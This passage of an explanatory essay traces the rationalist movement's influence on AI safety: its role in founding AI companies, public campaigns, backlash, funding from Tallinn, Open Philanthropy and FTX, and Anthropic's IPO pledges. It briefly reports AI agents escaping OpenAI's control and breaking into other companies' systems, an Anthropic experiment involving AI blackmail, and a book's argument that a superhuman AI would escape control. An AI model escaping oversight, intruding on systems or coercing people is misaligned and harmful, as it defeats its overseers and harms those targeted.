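2. Some of those people started or financed AI companies as a result.
3. These companies produced powerful AI sooner than the rest of the industry would have.
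4. Getting powerful AI sooner makes a catastrophe more likely.

The claim about persuasion is true of Altman, by his own account, but not of Hassabis or Legg, who were already convinced. The claim about starting companies holds for OpenAI and Anthropic if Bostrom's book and effective altruism count as part of the movement. If "the movement" means only the readers of LessWrong, both claims are weaker. Critics seldom specify which definition they are using.

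There is some evidence that the companies made powerful AI arrive sooner, though this is harder to establish. People who worried about AI helped to produce two of the advances that turned it into an industry. In 2020 ten OpenAI researchers, four of whom went on to co-found Anthropic, published "scaling laws", formulas that predict how much a language model improves with more data and computing power. These gave companies a reason to spend enormous sums on larger models. ChatGPT's success in 2022 also owed much to training models on people's judgements of their answers. Christiano, Legg, Amodei and three colleagues had developed an early version of this method in 2017, as a step towards making AI do what people want.

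The usual reply to the claim that the movement sped up AI is that AI was coming anyway. Google had the transformer, the chips, the data and large language models of its own. Christiano argued in 2023 that training on human judgements had sped up progress only slightly, because others would soon have found the method. The idea that AI could be dangerous didn't depend on Yudkowsky either. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1960, before I. J. Good's. If the movement did bring AI forward, a year or two seems more plausible than a decade.

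But the belief that AI was coming anyway helped cause the race to build it. Altman used it in his email to Musk, and Anthropic's founders gave a version of it as their reason for building the models they feared. Suppose three groups would each stay out of the race if the other two did, but each expects the others to go ahead. All three then build, and each can truthfully say that its own absence would have changed little, even though none would have built if all three had expected the others to stay out.

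Not everyone accepts that sooner is worse. Altman wrote in the same exchange that the safest combination was probably an early arrival followed by gradual improvement. The reasoning is that computer chips keep getting cheaper, so a later breakthrough could run on far more hardware at once and take everyone by surprise. The argument is respectable, but it is convenient for somebody who runs an AI company. It also assumes that companies won't rush to buy more chips after the breakthrough, and they did.

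Defenders also reply that the movement supplied many of the people who work on AI safety. As an invented example, suppose the movement brought powerful AI forward by a year, so that it was five years away instead of six, but raised the number of people working on safety from 300 to 1,000. They would do 5,000 person-years of work (1,000 × 5) in the time available, compared with 1,800 (300 × 6). On this measure, the lost year would outweigh the added people only if more than 833 people, rather than 300, would have worked on safety without the movement.

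The example is too favourable to the movement, because it assumes that all the work is useful. Some tasks, such as negotiating a treaty, depend more on time than on the number of people working on them. Some recruits who joined companies to make AI safer ended up making it more capable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, told the Inquirer that many people in the field risked being "too cozy with AI companies". *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts what mistakes the safety movement had made. Their answers included support for the leading companies, insularity and a reliance on theoretical argument.

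### A field that trusts its friends

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the AI safety community as an "epistemic community", a group that shares beliefs about what counts as knowledge and how to get it. They trace three ideas that brought several groups together: effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself. They find that the community develops and spreads these ideas by running online forums and giving careers advice, making forecasts about AI, publishing research papers, and offering prizes for work on problems it thinks important.

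Rationalist habits are visible in most of these. LessWrong is one of the forums, and the community states its forecasts as numerical probabilities, as its members expect of one another. But the study is about how beliefs spread, so it provides little evidence about whether they are true, since a forecasting platform can spread a bad forecast as easily as an accurate one.

Ahmed and colleagues raise concerns about who checks AI safety research, finding that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has an outsized influence on policy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on these findings to propose a code of practice under which researchers would publish their materials and let outsiders try to refute their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that by developing outside universities, the field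 avoided academia's baggage but perhaps also missed out on some of academia's strengths.

This description is becoming outdated. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) repeats the criticism that the field's ties to effective altruism and rationalism exclude other perspectives, but notes that the field has since broadened to include governance and the engineering of safe systems. Many of its newer members probably know Yudkowsky only by reputation.

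The movement has influenced policy partly through the jobs its early members took. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. AI companies' own rules for handling dangerous models also draw on the movement's ideas about catastrophe. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of the field's treatment of race, objects that companies write these rules internally, without democratic debate or consultation.

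### A bestseller, a scenario and a senator

For about ten years, the field's donors mostly funded efforts to persuade elite institutions. In 2025 its members turned to the general public, and three events in 2025 and 2026 brought people from the rationalist movement in front of a much larger audience.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems learn to do AI research and soon far surpass people. In one ending the companies slow down, and in the other the AI kills nearly everyone. Kokotajlo had posted a similar year-by-year forecast on LessWrong in 2021, and one of his co-authors belonged to the Samotsvety forecasting team. Vice President J. D. Vance said in May that he had read *AI 2027*. Of the movement's political successes, it owes the most to rationalist habits of thought, because it explains its estimates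 and gives dates against which critics can check its predictions.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was published on 16 September 2025 and immediately became a bestseller. It argues that engineers train modern AI systems without designing what those systems want, so a system much smarter than people would probably pursue goals nobody chose, and people would get no second try if it escaped their control. The book calls for an international halt. An anniversary post of the same title (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) lists praise from Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and notes that Congressman Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026.

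Alexander explained MIRI's particular appeal in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. While handing out grants, he had asked MIRI why he should fund it over groups with Harvard graduates or famous scientists, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". Most people in the field are unsure what to do, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares have a single demand that a politician can repeat.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont came close to repeating it. In February 2026 he went to California to meet people working on AI, and on 4 March he posted a video in which Yudkowsky and other experts answered his questions. In April he held a panel at the Capitol on AI as a threat to human existence (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, 2026). On 3 September he became the first prominent American politician to call for a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie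 Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Later that month he and Congressman Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026).

The documented links between the Sequences and Sanders's bill are a meeting and a video, and he had other reasons and other advisers. When he announced the trip, he complained mainly that a handful of billionaires were making decisions behind closed doors, as he has about other industries for decades. He invited the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra to a private Senate briefing on 16 September (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Tegmark and Cotra have links to the movement through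 the CFAR alumni at his institute and her years at Open Philanthropy, but Hinton reached his views after a career in universities and at Google. The movement probably helped Sanders to settle on a ban as the remedy, but he would have wanted to restrain the companies in any case.

Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, also wants curbs on AI. When he and Sanders spoke at the same event in Washington on 15 September, Sanders favoured a law and Bannon preferred a presidential order (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). There was little sign that either would come soon.

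Safety groups have also begun to pay people with large online audiences. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026, and 1.6 million for one video it paid a YouTube creator to make. The Inquirer described a training event in Berkeley where a video maker discussed his film about an Anthropic experiment. He said it drew few views with "blackmail" in the title, but ten million after he changed the word to "murder", a reference to a detail deep in the research paper.

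Yudkowsky's plan in 2009 was to teach people to reason before asking them to worry about AI. The videos skip that first step. The danger they describe may be real, and they may be a sensible way to influence a vote, but frightening viewers does not make them better at weighing evidence. The campaigns also haven't convinced the public yet. Marketing specialists working for the field found that people ranked human extinction lowest among their worries about AI, below lost jobs and damaged relationships.

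### The backlash

Political opponents of AI safety advocates call them "doomers". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections, make similar attacks with money from Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in the industry, and accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. In the spring of 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. An online account in the suspect's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and an OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The campaign group PauseAI unreservedly condemned the attack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* noted that the "doomer" canon behind the attack had also inspired Altman to found OpenAI.

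Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew attention to the movement itself. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), by a software engineer, retold its history from the Harry Potter novel to the Zizians and argued that readers needed to know it before they judged the warnings about AI. *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) went further and dismissed everyone else in the field as a smokescreen for the Berkeley group. The "sex cult" label is an opinion, but the smokescreen claim is plainly wrong about people such as Hinton and Bengio. Gyges also describes Yudkowsky as advocating the risk of nuclear war. That charge has a basis, because Yudkowsky wrote in a 2023 essay for *Time* that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs.

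Critics disagree about the movement's politics. *Whose Safety?* follows the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres in tracing rationalism and several related philosophies to the eugenics movement. Duncan's essay accuses the community of harbouring race science and sympathy for autocracy, and points to Thiel, who funded both Yudkowsky's institute and the work of Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants to replace democracy. Sacks and the super PACs, by contrast, attack the same people as enemies of American business who want more regulation.

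The movement's link to the far right is partly real. Yarvin commented on Overcoming Bias in its early days, and his followers argued on the same blogs as the rationalists. But Alexander wrote one of the best-known rebuttals of their ideas in 2013, and Thiel has since turned against AI safety and described Yudkowsky as a servant of the Antichrist. A shared donor shows who found the movement interesting in 2010, but is poor evidence of what its members want from AI policy now, when their most prominent ally in the Senate is a socialist.

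Other critics object to the warnings themselves. Bender and Hanna (2026), a linguist and a sociologist who present a podcast about AI hype, were unhappy with Sanders's turn towards existential risk. They have long argued that talk of extinction makes AI companies' products sound more powerful than they are and distracts from the harm those products already do. Evidence about AI could settle this disagreement.

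### When the source of an argument matters

Josh Marshall, an American political journalist, answered the scandal-mongers well while agreeing with much of what they say. In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, he called the popular versions of these philosophies absurd and admitted that the number of "doomers" who hold them gave him pause. But he wrote that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine" (ERL is his abbreviation for the three movements). Whether a machine smarter than people would obey them depends on the machine. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) was right to ask which of Yudkowsky and Soares's premises are still open.

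The origin of a belief matters to people who can't judge the argument themselves and rely on the number of experts who accept it. Suppose a member of the public gives the warnings a 1% chance of being right, and each expert's agreement doubles the odds. If ten experts reach their views independently, the odds are multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability rises to about 91%. If all ten took the idea from one blog and never checked it, they count as one expert, and the probability rises only to about 2%. Real experts fall somewhere in between. Hubinger and Coxon, for example, have seen the models from the inside, so their views don't rest only on what they read when they were young.

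Duncan's better argument is about conflicts of interest. Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese version of the essay, summarizes its conclusion that the people who assess AI systems and the people who build them belong to one circle of forty or fifty acquaintances, with nothing to prevent such conflicts. It proposes compulsory declarations of interest, independent repetition of safety tests and outside supervision. These measures make sense whether or not AI is dangerous. They would also apply to the engineers and investors who insist that it is safe, and who have a much larger stake in the answer.

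The public now has less need to take anyone's word about the dangers of AI. In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped OpenAI's control during their work and broke into other companies' systems. Yudkowsky and his co-authors cite this in their anniversary post as support for the book. But OpenAI and Hugging Face, one of the companies attacked, published their own accounts, and OpenAI had no reason to want such an incident. The break-ins don't prove that a superintelligence would kill everyone, but they do show that capable systems can act against their makers' wishes. Readers can learn this from Hugging Face's account, whatever they think of how rationalists live in Berkeley.

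## Who paid for the movement and what it now pays for

Several of the movement's donors hold shares in AI companies, so conflicts of interest are a problem for donors as well as for the people who test AI systems. For most of its history, though, the movement received little money, and it came from very few people.

### The first donors

Yudkowsky's institute began in 2000 with money from Brian Atkins, who had sold an internet company, and his wife Sabine. Peter Thiel started giving in 2006 and eventually gave about $1.6 million, which made him its largest donor for years. All three began giving before Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, found Yudkowsky's essays after leaving the company, arranged to meet him, and has credited the essays with turning him towards AI risk. He has since given far more than Thiel and is the clearest case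 of a reader who became a major donor.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and its own main donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 while expressing strong reservations about MIRI's research. The next year it promised $3.75 million over three years, partly because a leading machine learning researcher had reviewed one of MIRI's papers very favourably. The amounts below come from the foundation's grants database and the recipients' own reports.

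| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $14.8 million in five grants |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | CFAR | $1.04 million over two years |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | CFAR | $1 million over two years |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2021 | Anonymous cryptocurrency holder | MIRI | $15.6 million |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | MIRI | $4.4 million |

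Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI twice as much as it gave MIRI in total, although MIRI came to regard companies like OpenAI as the main danger. The two cryptocurrency gifts MIRI received in 2021 were worth more than all of Open Philanthropy's grants to it. They let MIRI go six years without a public fundraiser, and in that time it gave up its main research programme and began campaigning for an international halt to AI development. Open Philanthropy might not have funded that campaign, because it had also backed OpenAI.

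### What AI-risk money did to CFAR

CFAR had no such windfall. In a post for its 2025 fundraiser, CFAR says a large majority of its donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people worried about AI. They gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, other AI safety groups, or because they expected it to help in some other way. Much of its fee income came from effective altruists, who had heard that a workshop would make them better at doing good. They objected less to the $3,900 price because they counted it as a cost of that work.

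Salamon describes how this narrowed CFAR. She was constantly frightened about AI, and too tired to take much interest in guests who could make things or whose research habits differed from hers. Alumni learned to judge one another by how much they might help with AI. She contrasts the alumni with the commenters on Overcoming Bias between 2007 and 2011, who in her view engaged just as deeply without becoming a school of thought. Many staff worked more than sixty hours a week. Public criticism of CFAR made her panic, because she thought even a small group of critics could destroy the staff's morale.

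Salamon shared the donors' fears and wanted to recruit for MIRI, so the donors did not impose that aim on CFAR. But a business that taught reasoning badly would have lost customers, and the donors' money let CFAR keep going as long as it sent promising people to MIRI. CFAR's founders had once hoped to attract the kind of people who donate to art museums. Those donors would have had no reason to care about recruiting for MIRI, but few of them ever gave.

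The relaunched CFAR no longer asks for money on the ground that it will help with AI risk, and it is much poorer. In late 2025 it had about $129,000, enough for four months. For 2026 it expected to spend $72,000 on administration and $25,000 on curriculum development, to lose about $130,600 on four workshops, and to spend a net $20,000 to $50,000 on its venue on the Californian coast. The total, $248,000 to $278,000, is about half of what Open Philanthropy alone gave it each year from 2016. CFAR hoped to raise at least $125,000, and $200,000 if possible. It later reported on a crowdfunding site that it had fallen short of its goal, though donations had helped to pay for its 2026 workshops.

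The new CFAR still depends on a few donors. In 2025 it received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from one private donor. The fund distributes mostly Tallinn's money and exists largely to reduce the risk of human extinction, so people worried about AI are still funding CFAR, even though it has stopped promising them recruits. Salamon says she will close CFAR rather than return to the old approach if the new one cannot support itself.

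### The FTX grants and the bill for them

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, briefly seemed to offer a way to end this dependence. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million in grants and investments by September, much of it for work on AI and pandemics. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

American bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a failed company reclaim gifts it made while insolvent, because that money should have gone to its creditors. A charity may have to repay a grant even if it knew nothing of any fraud and has already spent the money. Effective Ventures, then the parent of several leading effective altruist organisations, agreed in 2023 to return $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. FTX's bankruptcy estate also sought nearly $5 million from Lightcone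 Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and CFAR, then Lightcone's legal parent.

Lightcone settled, using $1.7 million from Tallinn and an organisation linked to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, who treated the money as an advance on future gifts. Tallinn expects to pay Lightcone only half of what the fund recommends until the total withheld reaches $1.29 million.

FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. The estate sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying customers. If it had kept them until Anthropic's listing, they would have been worth tens of billions.

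### How LessWrong stays open

Lightcone Infrastructure helped build the software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to choose its grants, which totalled more than $80 million in five years. In the method, known as the S-Process, each of a group of advisers states how much good the first dollar to an applicant would do, and how quickly the benefit falls as the applicant receives more. The software works out how each adviser would divide a budget, always giving the next dollar to the applicant that would do the most good with it. Tallinn and any other donors then decide how much money to put behind each adviser's judgement. An applicant that one adviser strongly favours can therefore get a grant even if the others are indifferent, which would rarely happen if they voted.

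This spreads the judgement among more people, but in such a small community the advisers often know the applicants. Around half of them have usually had to stand aside when Lightcone applied, because they were friends of its staff. Suppose ten advisers each direct $1 million and each would give Lightcone $100,000. If all ten take part, Lightcone gets $1 million. If five stand aside, it gets $500,000, or $250,000 after Tallinn withholds half for the FTX advance. The rule against favouring friends is a good one, but here it reduces funding most for the organisation that has done most to bring the community together.

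Tallinn is also Lightcone's creditor through a company he owns, which lent it about $20 million to buy a former inn in Berkeley in 2022. The inn is now the Lighthaven conference venue, which cost about $3.6 million to run in 2025, including $1 million in interest, and earned about $3.2 million. LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects cost another $1.7 million. Lightcone also owed a year's interest postponed from 2024, so it needed $3.1 million in donations in total.

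Lightcone Infrastructure wanted to raise $2 million for 2026 and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June, *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, though some gifts may have come through other channels. Most of Lightcone's support now comes from individuals, because Coefficient Giving no longer funds it. According to Lightcone, Coefficient Giving's staff still think its work is good value but can't recommend a grant because of political and reputational constraints.

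The money buys a good deal of attention. The *AI 2027* scenario cost about $750,000, counting Lightcone's work on the website and the writers' work, and the site had about 10 million page views in 2025. That is seven or eight cents a view, though page views measure only the scenario's reach.

### A quarter of a trillion dollars

Anthropic's stock market listing has made all these sums look tiny. The company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three separate sources of charitable money. The values below use the offer price, and the employees' figures rest on an estimate by the news site TechCrunch.

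| Source | Shares | Value at $83 | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | Company has transferred the shares but set no timetable |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | About 800 million | $66 billion | Waits on limits on selling or giving shares |
| Founders' pledge of 80% | 1.35 billion | $112 billion | Not legally binding |

The total is about $249 billion, and the roughly 3 billion shares amount to nearly 18% of the company. This is close to the roughly 20% that Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes from Anthropic's own announcement. The value changes with the share price. At the closing price of $87.64 that Canelakes gives for 23 November, the founders' pledge alone would be worth about $118 billion. The fund may also grow, because Anthropic's board can add 2% of the company for each 50% rise in its value.

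Most of the employees' share comes from Anthropic's matching. The company gives three shares for every one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for every one pledged by newer staff, so an early employee who pledges $1 million sends charities $4 million. At $95 a share, TechCrunch estimates pledges of $23 billion and matching of $53 billion. That is an average match of 2.3 to one, which implies that about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher rate. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that shareholders bear the cost.

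The founders' promise is the largest and the least secure. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders can also give away money without giving up power. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the seven together hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share. Each founder keeps a say in how to use it even with as little as 2% of their original stock. A separate trust can appoint most of the board.

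### When the money can move

MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the stages in which Anthropic's prospectus allows the shares to be sold. Current and former staff, and directors other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Another 303 million become available for sale on each of 15 December and 5 January, then 353 million on each of 19 January and 2 February, and 1.7 billion soon after the company reports its 2026 results.

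Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The last restrictions end by mid-May 2027 for most holders and by 18 November 2027 for the founders, though both dates could move earlier depending on when the company reports its results.

A gift may then sit for years in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity. The donor gets the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later, with no annual minimum. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". He expects the people made rich by AI to feel more urgency. A widely read estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the intended giving from leading American AI firms at $37 billion a year or more. That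 would be a large addition, about 6% of the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025, but much less than headlines about pledges suggest.

### Where it is likely to go

The founders have not named recipients, and the company has said little about its fund except that it may make large grants to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. It says the fund might address AI's effect on jobs, and has separately committed $200 million to studying and dealing with that effect. It has also promised $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career people at nonprofits, and $50 million for Bay Area charities, where the first recipients included a food bank and a winter shelter. None of these plans and commitments looks much like the grants Open Philanthropy made to MIRI.

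Employees are more likely to give to effective altruism's usual causes of global health, animal welfare and AI safety. Coefficient Giving is an obvious channel for their donations. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, most of it to causes other than AI, and in July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. GiveWell recommends charities that mostly prevent deaths from diseases such as malaria. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their own stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it.

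Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, doubts that the new millionaires will be as generous as they say. A former Anthropic employee recalls an interviewer asking whether he would give away two-thirds of his shares, and not knowing whether the job depended on his answer. Stock argues that utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, can easily persuade themselves that spending on their own comfort serves the general good. FTX is some evidence for this, since Bankman-Fried had also promised his fortune to good causes, as Dina (2026) recalls in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*. Stock's suspicion applies best to the founders, who can change their minds, because employees cannot take back shares they have already placed in a donor-advised fund.

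### How much of this the rationalists can claim

The habit of giving comes from effective altruism and the older movement for careful charity from which it grew. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei wrote on GiveWell's blog in 2010 about his previous year's donation, and weighed how bad an adult's death is compared with an infant's. Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic founder, remembers a car journey when they were doctoral students on which they discussed how to investigate which causes did the most good. GiveWell opened in 2007, before LessWrong existed, and its founders came from a hedge fund. Peter Singer had been making the moral case for giving since 1972.

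Even effective altruism can't be credited with the whole $249 billion. Amodei says he is not currently affiliated with the movement. The company will decide how to spend the $70 billion in its fund and may well use it to help displaced workers. The employees' $66 billion is the part most likely to be given on effective altruist advice, but they could give it to other causes, such as their old schools.

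The rationalists' claim is narrower. Tallinn, who had become concerned about AI risk through Yudkowsky's essays, led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The movement also contributed indirectly to the fear of AI that helped bring the founders together. And rationalist writing helped put AI on effective altruism's list of causes, as the 2020 career survey suggests. These claims concern why the company exists and where some of the donations will go, and no one can sensibly convert them into a share of the money. So far nobody has publicly promised any of it to LessWrong, CFAR or MIRI. The $2 million that Lightcone sought for 2026 is less than 0.001% of the amount pledged.

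### Whether a few donors should shape a field

Critics worry that such concentrated funding lets a handful of people decide which ideas about AI survive. The record supports this worry. CFAR taught what suited donors who wanted recruits, and LessWrong nearly closed after one couple's foundation stopped funding it for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of the site's work. People who depend on a grant may also censor themselves without being asked, which a grant database would not show.

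The number of donors matters because they may make different mistakes. If each donor wrongly rejects an unusual but valuable project 70% of the time, five who judge independently will all reject it only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). But if all five consult the same advisers in Berkeley, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the applicant is little better off than with one donor.

The usual reply is that nobody else would have paid, which is largely true of the early years. Universities and government agencies showed almost no interest in the dangers of superhuman AI when Thiel and Tallinn began giving. Even in 2023, America's National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on safe AI systems in partnership with Open Philanthropy. A biased field may be better than none, provided that later researchers can still challenge its early ideas.

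This defence has weakened for AI safety, because governments and AI companies now pay for research too. Britain put £100 million into its AI safety taskforce in 2023. The defence still applies to the parts of the movement that teach reasoning. CFAR asked the whole community for donations in 2025 and missed a modest target, either because the public undervalues such work or because people who knew it well didn't think it was worth much. LessWrong did better, raising nearly $1.5 million in an appeal open to everyone, which shows that many small donors can replace a foundation when they use what they are funding.

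About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme. That would give the movement's causes more potential large donors than they have ever had, but these donors all work for one company, and their gifts are worth more when its shares rise. Lightcone has said that it is poorly suited to distribute such money because of its adversarial stance towards the AI companies. MIRI would be in an even stranger position, because it would be asking these donors to fund a campaign to halt the work that made them rich.

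## Whether the networks mattered more than the ideas

People in the movement have mostly given money, jobs and introductions to people they already knew. Some observers conclude that the rationalists mattered as a social circle, which almost any shared interest could have brought together. Others reply that the circle would have built quite different things, or nothing at all, if its members had held other beliefs.

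Part of the disagreement arises because "ideas" covers both techniques of reasoning, such as calibration and double crux, and claims about the world, above all the claim that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Most of the evidence that ideas mattered little concerns the techniques, while most of the evidence that they mattered a great deal concerns AI.

### The case for the network

The argument has three premises:

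1. The movement's teaching made little difference to how well its members reason.
2. Its large effects came about through friendships, shared houses and introductions.
3. Its ideas were mostly available elsewhere.

Scott Alexander, an insider, supports the first premise in his Slate Star Codex essay *The Craft And The Codex*. He wrote that, apart from the work of cognitive scientists unconnected to the movement, the art of rationality still consisted of "a couple of people writing blog posts". He thought members had already made the easy discoveries and had drifted away from practice. By contrast, beginners in fencing learn a little theory, such as the classical parries, and then repeat the same lunge a thousand times.

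Alexander offered his own blog as a partial remedy and likened it to a martial arts dojo. Its readers had argued at length over the economist Thomas Piketty's theory of inequality, and had to decide how far to discount a theory for its inventor's bias and how much an expert's fame should count. He hoped these judgements would carry over to other questions, such as whether charities should pay to treat children for worms.

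Alexander admitted that he had thought of this defence afterwards, and his best example shows how hard it is to check. Over several years he had come to trust science more, while a friend had come to trust it less. When they compared notes, they held much the same views about when to trust it. Alexander believed he had acquired good intuitions that he couldn't turn into rules. He may have, but only a record of predictions can show whether an intuition is sound if the person who has it can't explain it. One reader pointed out that this dojo had no instructors or belts, and another thought that Alexander was getting most of the practice.

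The best evidence for the second premise concerns careers. Many respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey first encountered these ideas partly through someone close to them. Anna Salamon counts the friends and collaborators people met at CFAR's workshops among the organization's successes. A LessWrong reader compared the site to a forum for a fad diet that doesn't work for most members, who keep coming back because their friends are there.

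Yet a year after a CFAR workshop, participants had no more friends they could confide in or stay with than before. Salamon could still be right, because a useful colleague need not be a close friend, and a network can have large effects through very few of its links. DeepMind's founders, for example, needed only one introduction to Peter Thiel. But the usual claim that alumni came for the techniques and left with friends is based on people's memories, not on any count.

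The evidence for the third premise comes largely from Eric Raymond, a programmer and open-source advocate about twenty years older than Yudkowsky. In *Rationalism before the Sequences* (2021) he traces much of Yudkowsky's material to analytic philosophy, science fiction, Zen Buddhism and Alfred Korzybski's General Semantics. He lists 26 works, and Yudkowsky told him he had read 18 of them. The rationalists' favourite maxim, that the map is not the territory, is Korzybski's. An earlier discussion, *Eric S Raymond Me and Less Wrong*, quotes Raymond as saying that he had learned much of the site's method from General Semantics long before, and another member replied that he had too.

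Raymond still credits Yudkowsky with making a teachable system out of scattered material, some of it nearly unreadable. Raymond's generation had no such system and no website where they could meet, so each of them spent decades piecing together a method alone. The premise is therefore true of where the ideas came from but much less true of who could get at them, because a maxim is easier to find and understand in a free blog post than in a difficult book from 1933.

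### The case for the ideas

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. The claim that AI could destroy humanity gave the most influential members their reason to act.
2. The institutions they built followed from that claim.
3. Similar people with other beliefs built other institutions.

The second premise is the easiest to defend. MIRI exists because of the claim, most of CFAR's donors gave because of it, and the workshops that CFAR and MIRI ran for computer scientists would have had no purpose without it.

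The ideas came first for a minority, such as Jaan Tallinn, who read the essays before he knew anyone in the movement. But The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* describes early commenters on LessWrong and Slate Star Codex as people who came for self-improvement and philosophical discussion, and Yudkowsky had barred AI as a topic in LessWrong's first weeks. Most readers probably didn't come because of AI, though some came to fear it later. A newcomer to Berkeley who wants company may start worrying about AI after a year of living with people who worry about it. The worry is then partly an effect of the network, and a survey that asks people years later what influenced them can't reliably separate the network's influence from that of the ideas.

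Effective altruism provides some evidence for the third premise. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), it began as a small project of Oxford academics. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord had founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. The group spent two months on polls and debate to choose a name for its new organisation. The final fifteen options included the Alliance for Rational Compassion, a name that would also have suited LessWrong.

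The Oxford group also attracted young, analytical people who liked to put numbers on moral questions. But its founding claim was that people in rich countries can save lives cheaply, and it produced giving pledges and careers advice. As more effective altruists accepted the claim about AI, some of their money and jobs moved towards it. According to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, the growth of the AI safety movement has led some people to regard effective altruism as a legacy that will fade, while others want it to refocus on global health and animal welfare.

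The comparison is imperfect because the two movements had different leaders, were based in different countries, and mixed from early on. Still, it counts against the view that the beliefs were incidental, because people with similar temperaments spent their time and money very differently depending on what they thought was true.

### The rallying flag

A third position is that nobody can separate the network from the ideas, because the ideas selected the people. Alexander's *The Ideology Is Not The Movement* (2016) proposes that groups of every kind, from religions to subcultures, begin with people who already resemble one another. In Alexander's theory, a belief or activity then serves as a "rallying flag" that brings them together. They develop their own culture, with heroes, jokes and grievances, and if that culture is too weak, the group eventually dissolves into the surrounding society.

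Alexander's extreme case is the Robbers Cave experiment, in which researchers took 22 similar boys to a summer camp in Oklahoma and split them into two groups of eleven. The groups became hostile almost as soon as they learned of each other. One group, the Eagles, gave up swearing because their rivals, the Rattlers, swore a lot. A visitor might have mistaken this difference for the cause of the rivalry.

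He then asks which beliefs make someone a rationalist. Many people value reason or use Bayesian statistics without belonging to the community, and plenty of members reject transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits. His half-joking answer, borrowed from the split in early Islam over who should succeed Muhammad, is that rationalists are the people who think Yudkowsky is the rightful caliph.

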